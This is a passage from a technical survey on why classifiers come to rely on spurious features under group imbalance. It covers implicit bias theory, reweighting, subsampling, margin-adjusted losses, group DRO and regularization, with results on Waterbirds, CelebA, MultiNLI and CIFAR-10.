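| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The spurious weight rises throughout training toward $\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, or 1.10. At that value the two groups' gradients on it cancel, because the majority has nine times as many examples but each minority example contributes a gradient nine times as large. The ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight falls only because the core weight keeps growing, and that growth slows as the gradients shrink. The ratio would not reach 0.01 until $t$ is about $10^{48}$.

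This fits the formula of Soudry and colleagues, $w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t)$. Here $\hat w$ has no spurious component, so the absorbed correlation is all in the remainder $\rho(t)$. They proved that for almost all datasets whose support vectors span the data, as they do here, the remainder converges to a fixed vector instead of fading away.

In an actual run, $t$ is roughly the number of steps times the learning rate. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 2,048 examples of this kind with a learning rate of 0.001, so $t=1{,}000$ corresponds to a million steps. In their plot, the spurious share of the weights seemed to level off at a higher value for larger $p$.

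The classifier still labels all four points correctly at all times after the start, because the core weight is always larger than the spurious one. In this dataset, then, statistical skew doesn't cause errors on its own, but it makes the classifier vulnerable to changes in feature strength between training and test data. At $t=1{,}000$, the classifier mislabels a minority example if its background is more than 5.8 times as strong as in training, or if its core feature is less than about a sixth as strong.

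### The general bound

Nagarajan and colleagues proved a similar result for all their "easy to learn" tasks, provided that the core features have the same distribution in the majority and minority training examples. That condition removes geometric skew. Let $R(t)$ be the size of the spurious part of the output divided by the size of the core part. Under the exponential loss, for large $t$,

$$\frac{C_1}{\ln t}\Big[\ln(1+p)-\ln\!\big(1+\sqrt{p(1-p)}\big)\Big]\ \le\ R(t)\ \le\ \frac{C_2}{\ln t}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

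where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants that don't depend on $t$. The upper bound uses the balance between the groups that appears in the four-point case. The spurious weight can't pass $\frac{1}{2B}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, while the core part of the output keeps growing like $\ln t$.

Soudry and colleagues' general rate of $1/\log t$ is the same for every group size. The new upper and lower bounds also depend on $p$, and both are zero when the groups are balanced. This dependence is mild when the majority share is already high, since raising it from 90% to 99% only about doubles the upper bound.

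### Duplicating the majority

Real datasets usually have both geometric and statistical skew. To separate them, Nagarajan and colleagues changed how often each group appeared without changing which examples were in it. They made two copies of each of 30,000 MNIST digits, one with a spurious channel that agreed with the label and one with a channel that disagreed. This control set has neither skew. They then added duplicates of randomly chosen copies from the agreeing group until it outnumbered the disagreeing group 10 to 1. The duplicates leave the max-margin classifier unchanged.

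When the spurious channel changed at test time, a fully connected network trained on the set with duplicates lost more accuracy than one trained on the control set. The set with duplicates has 5.5 times as many examples, so each pass through it takes more training steps. If extra steps only reduced a network's reliance on the spurious correlation, they should have made this gap in lost accuracy smaller.

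In the CIFAR-10 control set, every photograph appears once with each of the ten line patterns. Duplicating the copies whose pattern matched their class raised the total from 50,000 to 455,000 images. (The paper gives the resulting ratio as 10 to 1, but its counts give about 9 to 1.) A ResNet trained on the duplicated set again relied more on the lines.

These experiments show that group frequencies alone can increase a network's reliance on a spurious feature. They don't show that the increase fades like $1/\ln t$, because a deep network has many possible end points, and the frequencies may also affect which one it reaches. The slow fading is clearer in a linear model trained on the obesity data. Nagarajan and colleagues built two training sets of 500 examples with the same number of distinct people in each group, then duplicated examples so that the majority group made up 75% of one set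 and 85% of the other. The weight on the public transport feature was still shrinking slowly after 10,000 passes, and it shrank more slowly in the set with the 85% majority.

### How much longer the minority takes

In the four-point dataset, the minority takes $p/(1-p)$ times as long as the majority to reach any given margin, or 9 times as long when $p=0.9$. The delay depends on the model, though. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) analyzes a simplified network whose features are free parameters and finds that the delay grows with the square root of the imbalance, which would be a factor of 3 at 9 to 1.

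*When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) studies the delay without assuming a linear model. It splits the training loss into a majority part $L_1$ and a minority part $L_0$. A *stereotypical* predictor is a solution for $L_1$ alone, and a *representative* predictor is a solution for the whole loss. If $L_0$ is small and smooth enough, each stereotypical predictor has a representative one within $4\tau/\delta$, where $\tau$ bounds the slope and curvature of $L_0$ and $\delta$ is the smallest curvature of $L_1$ near its solutions.

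Gradient descent on the whole loss also lowers the majority loss everywhere except within $2\tau/\delta$ of a stereotypical predictor. Training therefore learns the majority along most of its path. If it arrives at a stereotypical predictor, it still has a short distance to cover, but the gradients there are tiny. Shrinking that distance to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its initial value takes a time of at least

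$$\frac{1}{\Lambda}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\Lambda$ is the largest curvature of the whole loss. In their one-dimensional example, with a learning rate of 0.01, covering 99% of the distance takes about 450 steps.

This bound applies to any approach to a solution and doesn't include the size of the minority. It is much less pessimistic than the result for statistical skew. Bachoc and colleagues assume that the loss has solutions at finite weights, where the remaining distance can shrink exponentially with time. On separable data the logistic loss has no such solution, and the spurious share shrinks only like $1/\ln t$.

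They measured the delay directly by training a ResNet-18 to tell cars from trucks, with cars making up about 3% of the images. Starting from a stereotypical predictor, the network needed 469 passes on average to settle near the representative one, although its weights changed by only 0.6% of their total length. That start was chosen to be unfavorable; from a random start, the network reached 99% training accuracy overall after 100 passes and on the minority after 140.

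A larger test on CIFAR-10 reduced the number of car images and kept the other nine classes at 5,000 each. The table gives the extra passes needed to reach 90% training accuracy on cars, as a percentage of the passes needed to reach 90% overall.

| Network | Optimizer | 50 cars | 500 cars | 1,500 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | SGD | 450% | 275% | 166% |
| ResNet-18 | SGD | 292% | 164% | 113% |
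| ResNet-101 | SGD | 145% | 90% | 64% |
| ResNet-18 | AdamW | 465% | 342% | 209% |

With 4,000 cars, there was no delay under SGD (stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small batch of examples at each step). The percentages depend heavily on the threshold. When the threshold was 99% accuracy instead of 90%, the figure for ResNet-18 with SGD and 50 cars was only 61%.

Cars are a rare class here, whereas the minority groups in Waterbirds have backgrounds that conflict with their labels. A test on satellite photographs of rivers and highways is closer to Waterbirds because its minority consisted of bluish images, about 3% of the total. The delay in that test was 45%.

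AdamW, a common variant of Adam, looks worse than SGD in the table partly because the delay is relative. AdamW often reached 90% overall accuracy sooner, so the same number of extra passes is a larger percentage. A follow-up, *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues, 2026), compares absolute speed. It bounds the time until training leaves the region where every step favours the majority, whichever small group is the minority. If the minority's influence on the loss is $\psi$, the bound grows like $1/\psi^2$ for gradient descent and like $1/\psi$ for idealized versions of Adam and Muon. Halving the minority's influence quadruples the first bound and doubles the second. These are upper limits, so they don't prove that Adam or Muon is faster on every problem.

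When Lezane and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test, accuracy on the minority group over the first 30 iterations averaged 86.0% with SGD, 91.8% with AdamW and 96.5% with Muon. Both groups passed 99% after iteration 40, so in this test the choice of optimizer mainly affected speed. The difference lasted longer in a small language model trained from scratch. Its loss on the rarest 5% of tokens rose and then fell with AdamW and Muon, but rose throughout the experiment with SGD. Muon may still rely on a spurious feature even though it learns rare examples quickly.

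### When longer training helps and when it hurts

Bachoc and colleagues recommend longer training and larger networks when the data contain a small minority. Longer training does help on the four-point dataset, though very slowly. But in Sagawa and colleagues' linear model, training to the end produces a classifier that memorizes the minority and relies on the background.

In the four-point dataset, only the core weight can raise the minority margin without lowering the majority margin. A model with many noise features can instead raise small minority margins by memorizing the minority examples, and the extra training then adds little or nothing to its accuracy on new ones.

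One of Bachoc and colleagues' experiments shows the second pattern. They trained XGBoost, a method that builds many decision trees, to predict income from census data. The minority was high-income women, about 3% of the training set.

| Training time | Minority training accuracy | Minority test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 55.3% | 52.6% |
| 7.7 seconds | 67.3% | 60.0% |
| 38.0 seconds | 79.9% | 59.8% |
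| 82.9 seconds | 85.3% | 59.6% |

After the first few seconds, training accuracy on the minority rose by another 18 points, but test accuracy did not improve. The delays on CIFAR-10 were also measured with training accuracy, so some of the apparent catching up there may be memorization, especially with only 50 cars. Memorization may also partly explain the shorter delays of larger networks. Bachoc and colleagues caution that their advice has to be weighed against the spurious correlations that Sagawa and colleagues found in overparameterized models.

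Longer training can also lower test accuracy. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned pretrained networks on CelebA and on the online comments in CivilComments, and gave the smaller class more weight or sampled it more often. On both datasets, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training to a level no better than without the adjustment. They trained on CelebA for about three times as long as usual, and the collapse there was worse than in earlier work with shorter runs.

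LaBonte and colleagues believe the networks overfitted the minority group within the smaller class, such as the blond men in CelebA. Balancing the classes makes each of those images count almost six times as much as an image from the larger class. This balancing would reduce statistical skew in a model that couldn't memorize those images.

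## Data imbalance: why reweighting loses its effect and subsampling does not

Reweighting can remove statistical skew. If the minority makes up 10% of the four-point dataset, multiplying its loss by 9 makes both groups' margins grow at the same rate, so the spurious weight stays at zero throughout training. But the max-margin classifier for that dataset ignores the background even without reweighting. On datasets where the max-margin classifier relies on the background, reweighting only delays that reliance.

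### A weight shifts the margin by a fixed amount

Under the exponential loss, multiplying the loss of an example with margin $m$ by $c$ gives

$$c\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln c)}.$$

An example with weight $c$ affects training exactly as an unweighted one would if its margin were smaller by $\ln c$. With 19 majority examples for every minority one, balancing the groups requires a weight of 19 on each minority example, which shifts its margin by $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$. This shift is nearly as large as a margin of 3, but only about a tenth of a margin of 30. On separable data the margins grow without limit, so the shift eventually has no effect on the direction of the model's weight vector.

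For whole-number weights, *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* gives a simpler argument. Giving an example a weight of 19 is equivalent to including it 19 times, and duplicates don't change the max-margin classifier.

The two-point example, with a hard majority example at $(0.5,1)$ and an easy minority example at $(2,-1)$, shows how slowly the effect fades. As in the four-point dataset, the two margins grow independently. If the minority example has weight $c$ and training starts from zero, the majority margin at time $t$ is $\ln(1+1.25t)$ and the minority margin is $\ln(1+5ct)$. Solving for the weights gives these ratios of the spurious weight to the core weight:

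| Time $t$ | No reweighting | Minority weight of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Limit | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The classifier mislabels a hard minority example at $(0.5,-1)$ once the ratio exceeds 0.5, which happens at about $t=11$ without reweighting and about $t=4{,}600$ with it. By the later time, the loss on the majority example is below 0.0002, so many people would already have stopped training. A larger weight delays the failure roughly in proportion to the square of the weight, but doesn't change the limit.

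### Early evidence from deep networks

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the effect of weighting also fades in nonlinear networks. They trained a convolutional network on 5,000 cat and 5,000 dog photographs from CIFAR-10, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to that share.

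The networks trained with different weightings also tended to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because each weighting's label was a majority vote over nine runs, which reduces random variation.

Byrd and Lipton also tested whether the weights failed only because cats and dogs are truly separable, in which case no weighting changes the ideal classifier. They flipped 5% of the training labels in each class. The network still fitted all the labels, and the weights still had little effect.

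The effect of the weights faded slowly. Practitioners usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four passes through the data, but with extreme weights, its predictions on a paraphrase-recognition task took more than 100 passes to settle. Weights may therefore still affect a short training run. One exception was a ResNet with batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network. The weights still affected this ResNet after 1,000 passes. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the normalization, and they could only speculate about why.

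Removing examples from one class made the network assign more test images to the larger class, and reweighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. None of these tasks had a designated spurious attribute, so the results show that loss weights lose their effect, but not that a network then relies on one, such as the background.

### Why removing majority examples changes the solution

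Removing an example also removes its constraint from the max-margin problem. If the core feature is noisy, a classifier that relies on it has to memorize some majority examples, but it doesn't have to memorize any that were removed.

In the training set of 1,000, the spurious rule had 50 exceptions and the core rule had about 159. If we keep all 50 minority examples and a random 50 of the 950 majority examples, the spurious rule still has 50 exceptions, but the core rule has only about 16. The core rule has fewer exceptions than the spurious rule when fewer than about 265 majority examples remain.

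The norms agree. With balanced groups, any weight on the spurious feature hurts one half of the data as much as it helps the other, so the best spurious-only separator gives it no weight and memorizes all 100 examples, for a squared norm of 100. The best core-only separator has a squared norm of about 47. When both features are available, the max-margin classifier uses a core weight of 0.66 and a spurious weight of 0. Its minority test error is about 16%, compared with 79% on the full training set. (This calculation averages over the noise. An actual sample of 100 would leave a small spurious weight by chance.)

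Sagawa and colleagues tested this approach, called *subsampling*, by discarding images at random until every group was the size of the smallest. This left 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds. On both datasets and in their simulation, larger models trained on the remaining data had lower average and worst-group error.

| CelebA model | Average test error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| Small, reweighted, all the data | 11.3% | 25.6% |
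| Overparameterized, 3.4% of the data | 11.1% | 15.1% |

The large model did much better on the worst group after training on about 5,500 images than the small one did after training on more than 160,000. Its average error was still more than twice the 4.6% that plain ERM reached. Some of that increase comes from not using gender, and some probably comes from having so little data. Sagawa and colleagues note that a large model and the full dataset both lower average error, but low worst-group error seemed to require giving up one of them.

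### Multiplying margins instead of shifting them

Several methods try to keep all the data without the weights losing their effect. One adds an offset $\iota_g$ inside the loss for each group $g$. At large margins $m$, the loss then has the form $e^{-m+\iota_g}$, which is $e^{-m}$ weighted by $e^{\iota_g}$, so the offset also loses its effect.

The factor $\Delta_g$ in the vector-scaling loss multiplies the margin instead, so it does not fade. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, introduced this loss and proved that for a linear model on any separable dataset, the weights and offsets have no effect on the final direction. The factors determine it, because the classifier approaches the solution of

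$$\min_w\|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta_{g_i}\,y_i(w\cdot x_i)\ge1\ \text{ for all } i.$$

If the factor is 1 for the majority and $1/19$ for the minority, each minority example needs a margin of at least 19, while each majority example needs only 1. That ratio stays the same however large the weights grow. In the two-point example, a minority factor of $1/4$ is enough to remove the spurious weight and gives the same solution as the correction Nagarajan and colleagues suggested.

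When all outputs are near zero at the start of training, an example's influence on the gradient is proportional to its factor, so a minority factor of $1/19$ initially makes each minority example count less instead of more. Behnia and colleagues correct this with the offsets $\iota_g=-2\ln\Delta_g$, which change the initial influence under the exponential loss from $\Delta_g$ to $\Delta_g e^{\iota_g}=1/\Delta_g$. If $\Delta_g$ is the group's share of the training set, this is the same as ordinary reweighting. The offsets thus balance the groups early on, and the factors take over later.

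Behnia and colleagues also proved that, without the factors, the worst-group error stays above a fixed level for any choice of weights and offsets if the core and spurious features are about equally strong and the imbalance grows quickly enough with the dimension. Under the same conditions, the error approaches zero with well-chosen factors. Their simulation with 200 training examples showed the same pattern.

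Kini and colleagues tested the losses on Waterbirds by training a ResNet-50 for 300 epochs. Some runs also used *group DRO* (group distributionally robust optimization), which trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over ten runs.

| Loss | Without group DRO | With group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic loss | 68.1% | 75.2% |
| Offsets only | 70.1% | 74.3% |
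| Factors only | 75.4% | 79.9% |
| Factors and offsets | 76.7% | 78.9% |

The factors account for nearly all of the improvement, as the theory predicts. Landbirds on land outnumber waterbirds on land by 62 to 1, but the factors set a target margin only about 3.5 times as large for the smaller group. Kini and colleagues chose the factors by a rule of thumb and did not tune them. Most of the standard deviations were around 2 points, so the small differences between the last two rows mean little.

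### A loss with a longer tail

Weights fade because the exponential loss turns them into shifts. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* instead uses losses that shrink like $1/m^\alpha$ at large margins. With $\alpha=1$, a weight of $c$ gives

$$\frac{c}{m}=\frac{1}{m/c},$$

so the weight divides the margin by $c$ instead of subtracting from it. For a linear model, gradient descent then approaches the direction of length 1 that minimizes $\sum_i c_i/m_i^\alpha$ while classifying every example correctly. Every example and its weight remain in this sum, unlike in the max-margin problem.

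A weight of 19 raises a margin by a factor of less than 19, because a larger margin also requires a larger norm. If the examples are perpendicular and equally long, the squared norm is proportional to the sum of the squared margins. Minimizing $\sum_i c_i/m_i$ at a fixed norm then makes each $m_i$ proportional to $c_i^{1/3}$. A weight of 19 therefore raises the margin by a factor of only about 2.7, and raising it by a factor of 19 would take a weight of $19^3$, or 6,859.

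This explains a surprising condition in the paper's main theorem. The theorem concerns two classes in high dimensions, with no spurious feature, where one class has $\tau$ times as many examples as the other. With $\alpha=1$ and a minority weight within a factor of two of $\tau^3$, the test error on balanced data can approach zero as the dimension and sample size grow. In the same setting, the max-margin classifier has error at least 1/8 if the imbalance is severe enough.

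The experiments used the cat and dog photographs, with ten times as many cats as dogs, and a random 2% of CelebA that included only 33 blond men. All the networks kept training after they reached 100% training accuracy. The table gives accuracy on balanced test sets. The stronger weights are the usual weights raised to the power 1.5 for the cat and dog photographs and 2 for CelebA.

| Dataset | Loss | No weights | Usual weights | Stronger weights |
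|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | Cross-entropy | 60.5% | 57.8% | 57.4% |
| Cats and dogs | Polynomial tail | 56.4% | 60.4% | 63.0% |
| CelebA | Cross-entropy | 79.6% | 79.3% | 78.7% |
| CelebA | Polynomial tail | 78.5% | 80.7% | 82.7% |

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for deep classifiers, has an exponential tail. Stronger weights improved accuracy only with a polynomial-tailed loss. Without weights, that loss did worse than cross-entropy on both datasets, so the longer tail helps only by making the weights effective.

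The same paper also reports a result that the theory of fading offsets doesn't predict. After tuning, a loss with offsets alone reached 66.9% on the cats and dogs, about the same as the polynomial loss at 67.3%. A network that fits every training example may not be close to its final direction, so a large offset can still matter when training ends. The vector-scaling loss did best, at 69.3%, but reached only 58.6% with settings in the range that Kini and colleagues had recommended.

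### What discarding data costs

Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, compare these remedies in a high-dimensional linear model. Each class has a Gaussian distribution around its own centre, and the centres are perpendicular. The parameter $s$ measures how strongly each centre stands out from the noise. The classes differ in size, but there is no spurious feature.

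For two classes with $N_{\min}$ and $N_{\text{maj}}$ examples and equal $s$, the max-margin classifier with no constant term has a minority error of about

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{s\sqrt{N_{\min}}}{\sqrt{1+N_{\text{maj}}/N_{\min}}}\right).$$

Adding majority examples raises the minority error. When every class has the same required margin, the classifier is roughly the sum of the minority inputs minus the sum of the majority inputs, so the noise from a large majority overwhelms the minority's contribution. Learning a constant term as well raises the error further, and the minority error approaches 100% as the dimension grows.

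With the best choice of margins for the two classes, the error becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{s}{\sqrt{1/N_{\min}+1/N_{\text{maj}}}}\right),$$

which falls when either class gets more examples. The best margins are inversely proportional to class size, so the classifier subtracts one class average from the other. An average over 950 examples has less noise than an average over 50, which is why discarding majority examples hurts this classifier. For $s=0.5$, the formulas give these minority errors:

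| Training set | Equal margins | Best margins |
|---|---|---|
| 950 majority, 50 minority | 21% | 0.03% |
| 50 majority, 50 minority | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Subsampling removes most of the harm from imbalance in this model, but adjusting the margins works better because it keeps the information in the 900 examples that subsampling discards. Mor and Carmon also analyze an offset added to the outputs after training, whose effect can't fade because no further training follows. When all the classes have equally strong signals, a well-chosen offset does at least as well as adjusting the margins.

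Their experiments supported most of these predictions for simulated data and for a kernel classifier on CIFAR-10 features, but the results matched only partly when they fine-tuned a whole network. The cat and dog results also fit the idea that discarding data hurts performance when only the classes are unbalanced. Balancing the two classes by discarding cats gave 58.5% accuracy, no better than the 60.5% without correction.

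On data with a spurious attribute, discarding data compares more favourably. In the tests on 2% of CelebA, all the methods had tuned settings where they had settings to tune, and every network fitted its training data:

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, with or without the usual weights | 79–80% | 43.1% |
| Vector-scaling loss | 82.6% | 51.3% |
| Polynomial tail with weights | 82.4% | 53.3% |
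| Polynomial tail with group DRO | 86.7% | 66.5% |
| Subsampling the groups | 82.3% | 72.1% |

Subsampling had the best worst-group accuracy even though it left only about 130 training images. It led the two losses without group DRO by about 20 points, but its lead over the polynomial loss with group DRO is uncertain because its standard error was 8.6 points. Mor and Carmon's argument against discarding data may not apply to spurious correlations, because extra majority examples in their model contain only noise and useful information about the class, while those in CelebA also contain the correlation with gender.

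### When balancing the classes leaves the groups unbalanced

Subsampling the groups requires group labels, which many datasets don't have. Class labels are always available, so a common substitute is to balance the classes and hope that the groups benefit. LaBonte and colleagues found that class balancing can fail both when it gives the smaller class more weight and when it discards data from the larger class.

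Waterbirds has 3.3 times as many landbirds as waterbirds. Discarding landbirds until the classes are equal also cuts the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56, and worst-group accuracy fell. CelebA has no such small group in its larger class. Discarding non-blond people keeps all 1,387 blond men and raises their share of the training set from 0.9% to 2.9%. On CelebA, discarding data gave 74.1% worst-group accuracy, the best of the methods that LaBonte and colleagues tried.

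A spurious correlation can stay strong even when the classes are balanced. Discarding non-blond people at random until the two CelebA classes are the same size leaves the share of women in each class about the same. Predicting hair color from gender alone would then be right about 71% of the time on the training set, compared with 50% for always predicting the same class.

LaBonte and colleagues proposed *mixture balancing*, which discards only part of the larger class, for example until the ratio is 3 to 1, and then corrects the remaining imbalance by sampling the smaller class more often (upsampling). This keeps more of the data than full subsampling and repeats the rare examples less often than upsampling alone. On Waterbirds, a 2-to-1 mixture reached 81.1% worst-group accuracy, compared with 79.9% for upsampling. A 3-to-1 mixture was best on CivilComments, at 77.6%, but on CelebA no mixture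 beat full subsampling.

The best method thus depends on which class contains the small group, and someone without group labels may not know which class that is. A validation set with class labels can help. On all three datasets, worst-class accuracy selected the same method as worst-group accuracy.

*Group Robustness under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025), a master's thesis by one of LaBonte's co-authors, reports the same failures and also studies retraining only a network's final layer on held-out data, which often improves worst-group accuracy considerably. Zhang's experiments suggest that, even when group labels are unavailable, the improvement comes mainly from better group balance in the held-out data rather than from the retrained layer converging to a max-margin classifier, which was one proposed explanation.

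## Regularization and early stopping: when they help and when they do not

Reweighting loses its effect in large models because training continues until they fit every example. Subsampling and altered losses avoid this problem while still letting the model fit all the examples it is trained on. An older remedy is *regularization*, which here means keeping the model from fitting its training data so closely. Its two common forms are an *$L_2$ penalty*, which adds $\lambda\|w\|^2$ to the loss, and *early stopping*, which ends training before the loss gets close to zero.

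In experiments, an $L_2$ penalty has improved some classifiers and made others worse. One reason to doubt that it would help is that it favours small weights, and the smallest-norm solution often relies on the background.

### Group DRO and vanishing losses

The best-known evidence comes from the 2019 paper in which Sagawa and colleagues introduced Waterbirds. They trained networks with group DRO, which minimizes the average loss of the worst group:

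$$\min_f\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(y_if(x_i)\big),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. Their algorithm gives each group a weight $q_g$. At each step it multiplies a group's weight by $e^{\eta\,\text{loss}}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and updates the model on the weighted loss. Ordinary reweighting takes only a group's size into account, but these weights also respond to how hard the group is.

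Group DRO has almost no training loss left to reduce once a model fits all its training data. In Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land are 1 in 86 of the training images, so their average loss can be at most 86 times the overall average. If the overall average is 0.0001, theirs is below 0.009. Any model that is nearly optimal for ERM is then nearly optimal for group DRO, whether it recognizes the birds or memorizes the images whose background doesn't match the bird.

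### Results on three datasets

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never". The smallest group, in which the second sentence contains such a word but follows from the first, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

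With standard settings, the ResNets had a penalty of $\lambda=0.0001$ and trained for 300 passes on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. BERT had no penalty and trained for 20 passes. The strong penalties were $\lambda=1$ on Waterbirds and $\lambda=0.1$ on CelebA. With early stopping, the ResNets trained for one pass and BERT for three. The table gives test accuracy.

| Dataset | Regularization | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
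|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| | Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| | Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| | Strong penalty | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| | Early stopping | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 82.5% | 65.7% | 82.0% | 66.4% |
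| | Early stopping | 82.8% | 66.0% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, every model classified at least 99% of its worst training group correctly. Group DRO's worst-group test accuracy was no better than ERM's on CelebA and only slightly better on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds it was 17 points higher, so the group weights may still have had some effect there after 300 passes through the training data.

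Regularization raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy on all three datasets but lowered ERM's on both image datasets. A regularized model can't fit every example, and ERM gives up accuracy on the small groups because errors there add least to the average loss. After one pass through Waterbirds, ERM classified only 7.1% of its worst *training* group correctly, compared with 74.2% for group DRO. One pass is fewer than 40 gradient steps, and statistical skew influences an unweighted model most at this early stage.

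The comparison between penalties doesn't fully isolate the penalty's effect, because the strong-penalty runs also used a learning rate 10 or 100 times lower. Training was unstable at the higher rates. The early-stopping runs show the same pattern with the standard settings, so the learning rate is unlikely to be the main cause.

For BERT, penalties from 0.01 to 10 gave worst-group accuracy similar to or below that of no penalty. Early stopping was the only form of regularization that helped on MultiNLI.

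### Adjusting for group size, and the comparison with fixed weights

Even with a strong penalty, accuracy fell more from training to test for small groups than for large ones. On Waterbirds, it fell 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group, to each group's loss before taking the maximum. The term is constant, so it has no gradient, but it makes the algorithm treat a small group as the worst one until its training loss is well below the other groups' losses. With $C=2$, the term is 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land.

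The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 2.9 points.

They also compared group DRO with fixed weights that balance the groups. For each method, they chose the penalty and stopping point that gave the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data.

| Dataset | ERM | Fixed weights | Group DRO |
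|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO improved on ERM by 11 to 41 points. On the image datasets, fixed weights gave most of the same improvement. Group DRO's remaining lead on Waterbirds may come from the size adjustment, which only group DRO could use, since it had reached 84.6% with a strong penalty but no adjustment. On MultiNLI, fixed weights did worse than ERM, apparently because balancing the groups by size overemphasized the rarest group at the expense of the others.

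If the loss is convex, the group DRO solution is always a minimizer of the weighted loss for some fixed set of weights. Sagawa and colleagues proved this and gave a small counterexample for non-convex losses, which include those of deep networks. Even in the convex case, finding the right weights requires solving the group DRO problem first.

### How strong the penalty has to be

In the appendix to their 2020 paper on overparameterization, Sagawa and colleagues varied the regularization penalty from $10^{-9}$ to $10^2$ for logistic regression on 10,000 random features, trained on Waterbirds and on their synthetic dataset. Reweighted models had their lowest worst-group error under a strong penalty that left some training examples misclassified, and their lowest average error with almost no penalty. ERM models had high worst-group error at every setting. Models trained on subsampled data did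 reasonably well at most settings.

A strong penalty did not always prevent larger models from doing worse. At $\lambda=0.1$, a small reweighted model had the lowest worst-group error on CelebA and the synthetic data, while larger models seemed to do better on Waterbirds. At $\lambda=10$, larger models did better on both Waterbirds and the synthetic data.

This may be partly because a fixed $\lambda$ constrains a larger model less. With 100 times as many random features, a model can produce the same output with weights 100 times smaller, which reduces the squared norm by a factor of 100. The penalty made little difference in models too small to fit their training data.

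*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proved that a weak penalty can't be enough for any method that multiplies each example's loss by a weight, even if the weights change during training, as they do in group DRO.

The simplest case is a linear model with more dimensions than examples, trained with the squared loss. Every gradient step adds some combination of the training inputs to the model's weights. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the labels. Reweighting the examples changes the path to that solution, but training still converges to it.

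For very wide networks trained with the squared loss, if a penalized model's training loss ends below $\varepsilon$, its outputs provably differ from those of unpenalized ERM by at most order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. A penalty therefore has little effect on the outputs if the model still fits the training data almost perfectly. In a demonstration with six handwritten digits, a linear model reached the same weights under ERM, reweighting and group DRO when the penalty was 0.1. With a penalty of 10, the training loss stayed above zero and the three solutions differed.

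The corresponding result for the logistic loss is weaker. It guarantees that the penalized network agrees with a max-margin classifier only on inputs where that classifier's output exceeds a threshold proportional to $1/\sqrt{\ln(1/2\varepsilon)}$. Reducing the training error bound from 1% to one in a million only about halves this threshold. A classifier that fits nearly all its training data may therefore still differ from ERM on many inputs.

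### How a penalty restores the group weights

The linear model with noise features makes it possible to calculate what a penalty does. The squared loss $(1-\text{margin})^2$ gives an exact answer. Let example $i$ have weight $c_i$, and let $r_i$ be its shortfall, which is 1 minus the margin it gets from the core and spurious features alone. With $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2=1$, raising the margin by $s$ through memorization adds $s^2$ to the squared norm. The best $s$ minimizes

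$$c_i(r_i-s)^2+\lambda s^2.$$

The solution is $s=\frac{c_i}{c_i+\lambda}\,r_i$, and the remaining cost is

$$\frac{c_i\lambda}{c_i+\lambda}\,r_i^2.$$

The model therefore learns the same core and spurious weights as a model that can't memorize and weights example $i$ by $c_i\lambda/(c_i+\lambda)$. If $\lambda$ is much smaller than every $c_i$, this weight is about $\lambda$ for every example, so the original weights have almost no effect. If $\lambda$ is much larger than every $c_i$, the weight is about $c_i$, and reweighting works as it does in a small model.

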